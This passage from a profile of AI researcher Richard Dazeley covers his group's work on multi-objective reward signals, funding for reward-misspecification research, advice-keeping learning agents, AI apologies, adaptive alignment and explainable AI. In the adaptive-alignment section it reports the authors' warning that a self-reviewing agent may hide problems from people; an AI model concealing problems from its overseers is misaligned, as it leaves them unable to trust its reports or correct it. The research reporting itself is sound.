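An ordinary agent needs to receive rewards only while it learns. An agent with a non-linear utility function often needs them after training too, because the right action depends on the rewards it has received so far. In the paper's example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses one of the same two rewards. Utility is the lower of the two totals. If the agent observes the first reward, it can pick the other and always end with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it doesn't, it picks the same reward again half the time, which gives a utility of 0, so its average utility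 is 2.

This isn't a problem in a video game, because the rewards are still available after training. But the trainers of a robot that folds clothes may have used thermal cameras and motion sensors to work out the rewards, and customers won't have those at home.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards, but it has to be in place from the start. In the example, it would predict the average of the first payment, (2, 2), which doesn't show which payment the agent received. If the agent could instead take a safe route that always pays (3, 3), it should, because 3 is better than an average of 2. An agent trained on the true rewards would never have learned to prefer that route.

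The extra burden comes from non-linear utility, since the robot with the single evening reward also has to track its totals. It should also be smaller for the 2021 low-impact agents. Their potential depends only on the current state of the room, so an agent that can see where the chair is and knows where it started can work out its impact without a separate signal.

### Paying for the safety work

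The group has had little money for this work. In February 2024 it received US$83,000 from Founders Pledge, a UK-based charity, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's application process. This is apparently the A$127,000 grant that Federation announced that June, since the sums match at the exchange rate of the time. The grant went to Vamplew and Foale and paid for a research assistant until mid-2025.

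The three then sought more funding through the site Manifund with *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*. The proposal addresses the mistakes people make when writing rewards, which using separate rewards doesn't solve by itself. Several people would each write a reward for the same task without consulting one another. The agent would receive all the rewards as a list and might, for example, maximise whichever was lowest. NASA tried something similar with software in the 1980s, on the theory that programmers who work separately make different errors.

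The plan depends on that theory. People who read the same description of a task can easily overlook the same thing, and so can language models, which the team also wanted to try as reward writers. The applicants named this as one of two main risks but thought it very unlikely, citing earlier research on rewards written by people. They planned to start with the data from that research, then pay about 100 people to write rewards for a harder task, at a total cost of about US$600. Most of the budget was for the assistant's salary. The Manifund listing shows no outcome, so it is unclear whether the bid succeeded.

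In the same application, the team said its progress on safety was "slower than ideal due to a lack of funding", because its members had to spend their time on funded projects. For Dazeley, those were mainly the defence contracts.

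## What do Dazeley and the doctoral students work on now, and why?

Dazeley's interests at Deakin University include reinforcement learning, human alignment, and building knowledge acquisition and prudence analysis into machine learning. Adam Bignold's research at Federation University, which Dazeley co-authored, is the clearest example of this last interest.

### Former students

The number of doctorates Dazeley has supervised is unclear. Deakin University's older profile lists no completed supervisions, but it presumably covers only Deakin. In their Manifund application, Dazeley, Vamplew and Foale said they had supervised at least 20 research students between them, including master's students, but didn't say who supervised whom.

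Federation University lists Vamplew's former doctoral students by topic. Four of the topics match papers that Dazeley wrote with students:

- rule-based advice for learning agents (evidently Bignold's)
- prudence analysis for internet banking fraud (evidently Maruatona's)
- reinforcement learning in adversarial games
- measuring how well AI explanations work

Federation University's *A/Prof Peter Vamplew* links the last two to Budi Kurniawan and Charlotte Young, and lists Vamplew as their primary supervisor. He was only an associate supervisor for the first two, so their primary supervisor was someone else, quite possibly Dazeley.

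### Advice that an agent keeps

A learning agent spends a lot of time on bad actions before it finds good ones. A human trainer can shorten this by recommending the next action or by judging the last one. In earlier systems, the agent used each piece of advice once and discarded it, so the trainer had to repeat it whenever the same situation came up. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) changed this so that the agent keeps the advice and the trainer can phrase it as a rule that covers many situations, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right".

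They stored the advice in the plain version of ripple-down rules because the agent needs a single recommended action. A trainer who disagrees with the agent's next action recommends a better one and adds an exception, much as a pathologist corrected PEIRS.

Because Bignold's agent stores bad advice along with good, it follows stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often after each practice run, until it relies on what it has learned for itself. A version that always followed stored advice began well, but it collected so many wrong recommendations that it eventually got stuck.

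The main test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill and must first back up the left slope to gain speed. Bignold and colleagues used simulated trainers and set the "realistic" ones to match people in an earlier trial, which they described in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In that trial, people who recommended actions were right about 95% of the time, compared with only 48% for people who judged past actions.

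With realistic recommendations, the agent that discarded advice interacted with the trainer an average of 134,590 times, while the agent that kept advice did so 255 times and learned faster. The drop is partly due to the test's design, since the simulated trainer never repeated itself to an agent with a memory and the researchers had divided the problem into only 400 situations. More surprisingly, an agent with a memory learned faster than an unassisted one even when more than half of the trainer's judgements were wrong. But when Bignold and colleagues cut the accuracy of the recommendations to half the realistic level, the agent did better if it forgot them.

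Rules reduced the trainer's work again, with little difference in performance:

| Task | Interactions, one situation at a time | Interactions, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 254 | 2 |
| Simulated driving | 232 | 2 |

Mountain car makes the method look better than it is, because two rules are enough to solve it: accelerate right if the car is moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. The driving task is a better test because the rules only steer the car away from obstacles, and the agent still has to learn how fast it can go.

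The simulated trainers also had their rules ready, whereas a person would have to think of them. Bignold and colleagues expected coming up with rules to take more time and thought than giving simple advice, but did not measure this. Incomplete knowledge can also do harm. The agent did worse with a trainer that could advise only on the bottom of the valley than with no trainer, probably because it relied on the advice for too long.

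### The nine current projects

Deakin University lists nine doctoral students under Dazeley's current supervision.

| Area | Student | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safety | Hadassah Harland | Agents that apologise |
| | Emil Mittag | Agents that recognise unfamiliar situations |
| Learning methods | Adrian Ly | Stable deep reinforcement learning |
| | Lakpa Dorje Tamang | Models that adapt to unfamiliar data |
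| Applied work | Dhiraj Neupane | Detecting faults in machinery |
| | Tianyuan Liu | Robots that move objects without grasping them |
| | Yinghui Li | Filling gaps in three-dimensional scans |
| | Hao Xu | Analysing table tennis matches |
| | Supriya Roy | Measuring emotions in virtual reality |

Judging by their project titles, only Harland and Mittag work directly on AI safety. Tamang's project could also count under a broad definition, because a model given unfamiliar data can fail without warning. More than half of the projects are applied, and Xu's has the same title as the grant from Table Tennis Australia. The list doesn't separate principal from associate supervision, so it is weak evidence of Dazeley's own priorities.

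Mittag's problem is similar to the one in Dazeley's thesis, where an expert system had to warn when a case was beyond its knowledge. The problem is harder for a reinforcement learning agent because the agent's own actions can lead it into even less familiar situations.

Ly works on the deadly triad, researchers' name for three techniques that agents often combine: estimating the value of actions with a neural network, updating those estimates from other estimates, and learning from actions that the agent's present policy wouldn't choose. Each technique is useful, but together they can make the estimates grow without limit. This is basic research on learning, but it also matters for safety, because an agent with runaway estimates can't be relied on to respect a safety objective.

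### Apologies

Harland's project is about what an agent should do after it has upset someone. In *AI apology* (2023), Harland, Dazeley and colleagues proposed and tested what they called the first method of aligning an agent's behaviour through apology. The agent acknowledges what it did, explains why, and says how it will behave in future.

Suppose a cleaning robot starts vacuuming next to somebody on the phone, and the person looks annoyed. If the robot has separate rewards for cleaning and for avoiding disruption, it can report that it put cleaning first, apologise, and give more weight to avoiding disruption next time. A robot that received only the sum of the two rewards would find it much harder to work out what to explain or change. CSIRO's *AI Apology*, a summary of the project, adds the social aim of repairing the person's trust.

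Harland, Dazeley and colleagues then reviewed research from 2020 to 2023 in *AI Apology: A Critical Review of Apology in AI Systems* (2024), since published in a peer-reviewed journal. They break an apology into five elements: the offender, the recipient, the offence, the interaction between the two parties, and the outcome. They also found twelve components that people use in effective apologies. In their example, a waiter spills coffee on a customer's book while checking a phone. The waiter says sorry, takes the blame, explains the distraction, offers to replace the book and promises to put the phone away. Actually replacing the book is a separate component, which they call demonstration.

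The review treats apology as a way to recover from misalignment. An apology can comfort the person, show that the offender accepts a standard of conduct, and tell the person what to expect next time. The third function is the most useful for safety. An apology that only comforts could make people trust a machine too much, which Harland and colleagues warn can put users at risk. Some earlier studies they cite had mixed results. In one, a robot's apology made people like it again but did much less to restore their opinion of its intelligence.

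Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots built on language models can offer only rote apologies. This criticism applies less to Harland's agent in one respect, because the agent changes its behaviour. But there is no more reason to think that it feels regret, which is also one of the twelve components, than to think that a chatbot does.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports an experiment with 162 participants that compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies for chatbot errors such as bias and invented facts. Participants generally preferred the explanatory ones. People may therefore not need an apology to express regret, and the result supports the group's emphasis on explanation, at least for chatbots.

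In October 2024 the group took its work on changing an agent's behaviour further. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024), which Dazeley co-authored, proposes an agent that learns a set of policies in advance, each suited to different preferences. The agent starts with the policy that seems most likely to suit the user. After each interaction it looks for signs of the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sigh, and switches to another policy if the current one seems wrong. The agent reviews the results and chooses the new policy itself, whereas in the practical guide to MORL the user does both.

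One formula they suggest for the adjustment is:

Δ = α × ζ × (R_observed − R_ideal) − τ

The agent does this calculation separately for each objective. Δ is the change in how much the objective matters, ζ (zeta) is the user's reaction on a scale where zero is neutral, and the bracket compares the agent's reward with the ideal reward. The settings α and τ control how strongly and how readily the agent responds.

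Suppose α is 1 and τ is 0. If the user's reaction is −2 and the robot is three points short of the ideal on avoiding disruption, the change is (−2) × (−3) = 6, so the robot becomes more careful. If the user is pleased instead, with a reaction of +2, the change is −6 and the robot becomes less careful, which makes sense because the user evidently didn't mind the disruption.

If the user frowns at bad news on the phone, the formula will still lead the robot to attribute the frown to whichever objective fell short. Harland and colleagues say the framework assumes that the agent reads reactions correctly and that it can find a better policy once it knows what is wrong. The paper contains no experiment, so it tests neither assumption.

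They acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that the agent corrects itself only after it has done something unwelcome. Users change their behaviour in the meantime, so the correction always lags behind. They also warn that an agent that reviews itself may hide problems from people. They propose combining the method with others that predict preferences beforehand, and adding explanations and repair. This seems reasonable for vacuuming but would not help with an irreversible mistake.

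### Explanations

Dazeley has most clearly taken the lead in the research on explanation, where he was first author of both main papers. The earlier one, *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021), argued that most work on explainable AI covers only how a system got from an input to an output. For example, software can highlight the part of a photograph that led a program to label it "dog". This helps a developer find errors, but people who share a road with a driverless car will want to know more.

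They took their levels from the study of animal behaviour. A vervet monkey may give an alarm call automatically when it sees a snake. It may move towards a patch of colour because it wants fruit, or it may see a zookeeper with a bucket and conclude that the keeper intends to feed it. Each case needs a different kind of explanation. For machines, their main example was an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. They listed several explanations that such a car might give, which fit the levels like this:

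| Level | What it explains | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order, or reactive | The response to immediate inputs | The car did not recognise a person with a bicycle |
| First-order, or disposition | Goals, beliefs and memories | It was keeping to the right lane for an exit |
| Second-order, or social | Beliefs about what others are thinking | It believed the person was giving way |
| Nth-order, or cultural | Beliefs about what others expect of it | It believed the person expected it to continue |

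Another kind, meta-explanation, describes how the system produced the explanation itself. An explanation can be persuasive but false, so Dazeley and colleagues wanted people to be able to check that a system wasn't hiding its real reasons.

The actual accident fits the scheme badly. According to preliminary findings that they cite, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had left emergency braking off to prevent erratic driving. A person therefore made the decisive choice, and a car that explained only its own reasoning would have left that choice out.

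"Conversational" in the title refers to how much to explain. A passenger, an accident investigator and a lawyer need different answers, and too much detail can be as unhelpful as too little. Dazeley and colleagues proposed that a system should start at a suitable level, check for signs of confusion, and then go deeper or change level. The paper has 108 citations in Scopus, according to its page at the Universidad Central de Chile. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), an outside paper, combined the levels with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication.

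In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) applied the idea to learning agents. They adapted Böhm and Pfister's psychological model of how ordinary people explain behaviour into a chain of causes. For example, a cleaning robot detects a person on the phone (perception), which pushes its concern about disruption past a threshold (disposition). It switches from cleaning to keeping quiet (goal) and leaves the room (action), so the floor stays dirty (outcome). The framework also includes cultural expectations and events outside the agent's control, such as a wheel slipping.

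An explanation rarely needs the whole chain. If the owner asks why the floor is dirty, "you were on the phone" may be enough. People similarly explain a scratched hand by saying they tripped.

Reinforcement learning suits this kind of explanation because each action helps to bring about the next situation, which gives the system a sequence of causes to describe. A program that labels photographs, by contrast, treats each one separately. Dazeley and colleagues found that most existing work on explaining reinforcement learning agents covered only perception, action and outcome. That is enough when an agent has one fixed goal that everybody knows, but an agent that balances several objectives also needs to explain which one it was favouring. It has the information to do so because it keeps the reward for each objective separate.

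Both papers are mainly surveys and designs for future systems, so they can't show that people would understand or trust a machine more if it worked this way. Young's doctoral topic, measuring whether explanations are effective, addresses that gap.

### Dazeley's public reasons

The Future of Life Institute asks researchers in its community why they care about existential safety, meaning protection from AI that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Dazeley's answer is mostly about everyday life. He wants AI systems to fit into society safely and ethically, and to explain their behaviour clearly enough for people to trust them. He describes safety as a trade-off between doing a task, avoiding harm to the surroundings and behaving predictably, and concludes that "some risk is required". His answer is undated but mentions the apology research, so it is probably from 2022 or later.

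The view dates back to at least 2021, when Dazeley and colleagues pointed out in their paper on levels of explanation that a car that always gives way would confuse other drivers, who expect it to take its turn. Too much caution can therefore create danger as well as delay, but the example doesn't show how much risk is acceptable when the possible harm is far greater than a car crash.

In October 2022 Dazeley was the only Australian guest at a Berkeley workshop on "Provably Safe and Beneficial AI", according to the Manifund application. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about badly specified objectives, arranged the workshop with money from the US National Science Foundation. Provable safety can be consistent with Dazeley's acceptance of risk, because a proof can set a limit on risk without removing it.

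On 10 July 2023, Dazeley discussed artificial general intelligence in *Responding to a world with AGI*, an episode of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show. The conversation covered what such a system might look like and how engineers and governments should respond. He later sent the host corrections to the dates he had given for early forecasts about AI. One of these was Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years.

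He was similarly wary of forecasts in Deakin University's *Is AI technology destined for greatness or destruction?*, an undated article whose mentions of ChatGPT and recent calls for a pause in AI development suggest it was written in 2023. He said that with thousands of researchers working separately, one unexpected breakthrough can make a prediction wrong. He still predicted that the next step would be systems that divide a request into parts, send each part to a suitable AI and combine the answers, which is roughly how many AI agents work in 2026.

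In the same article, Dazeley called AI a net positive for society, partly because ageing populations will leave fewer workers. He thought a pause was unlikely because any country that blocked development would fall behind. His main worry was how people would use the technology. He wanted a certification system for AI, like the laws societies developed over centuries to keep companies in line with the public interest. He said work on this system "should have started well before now".
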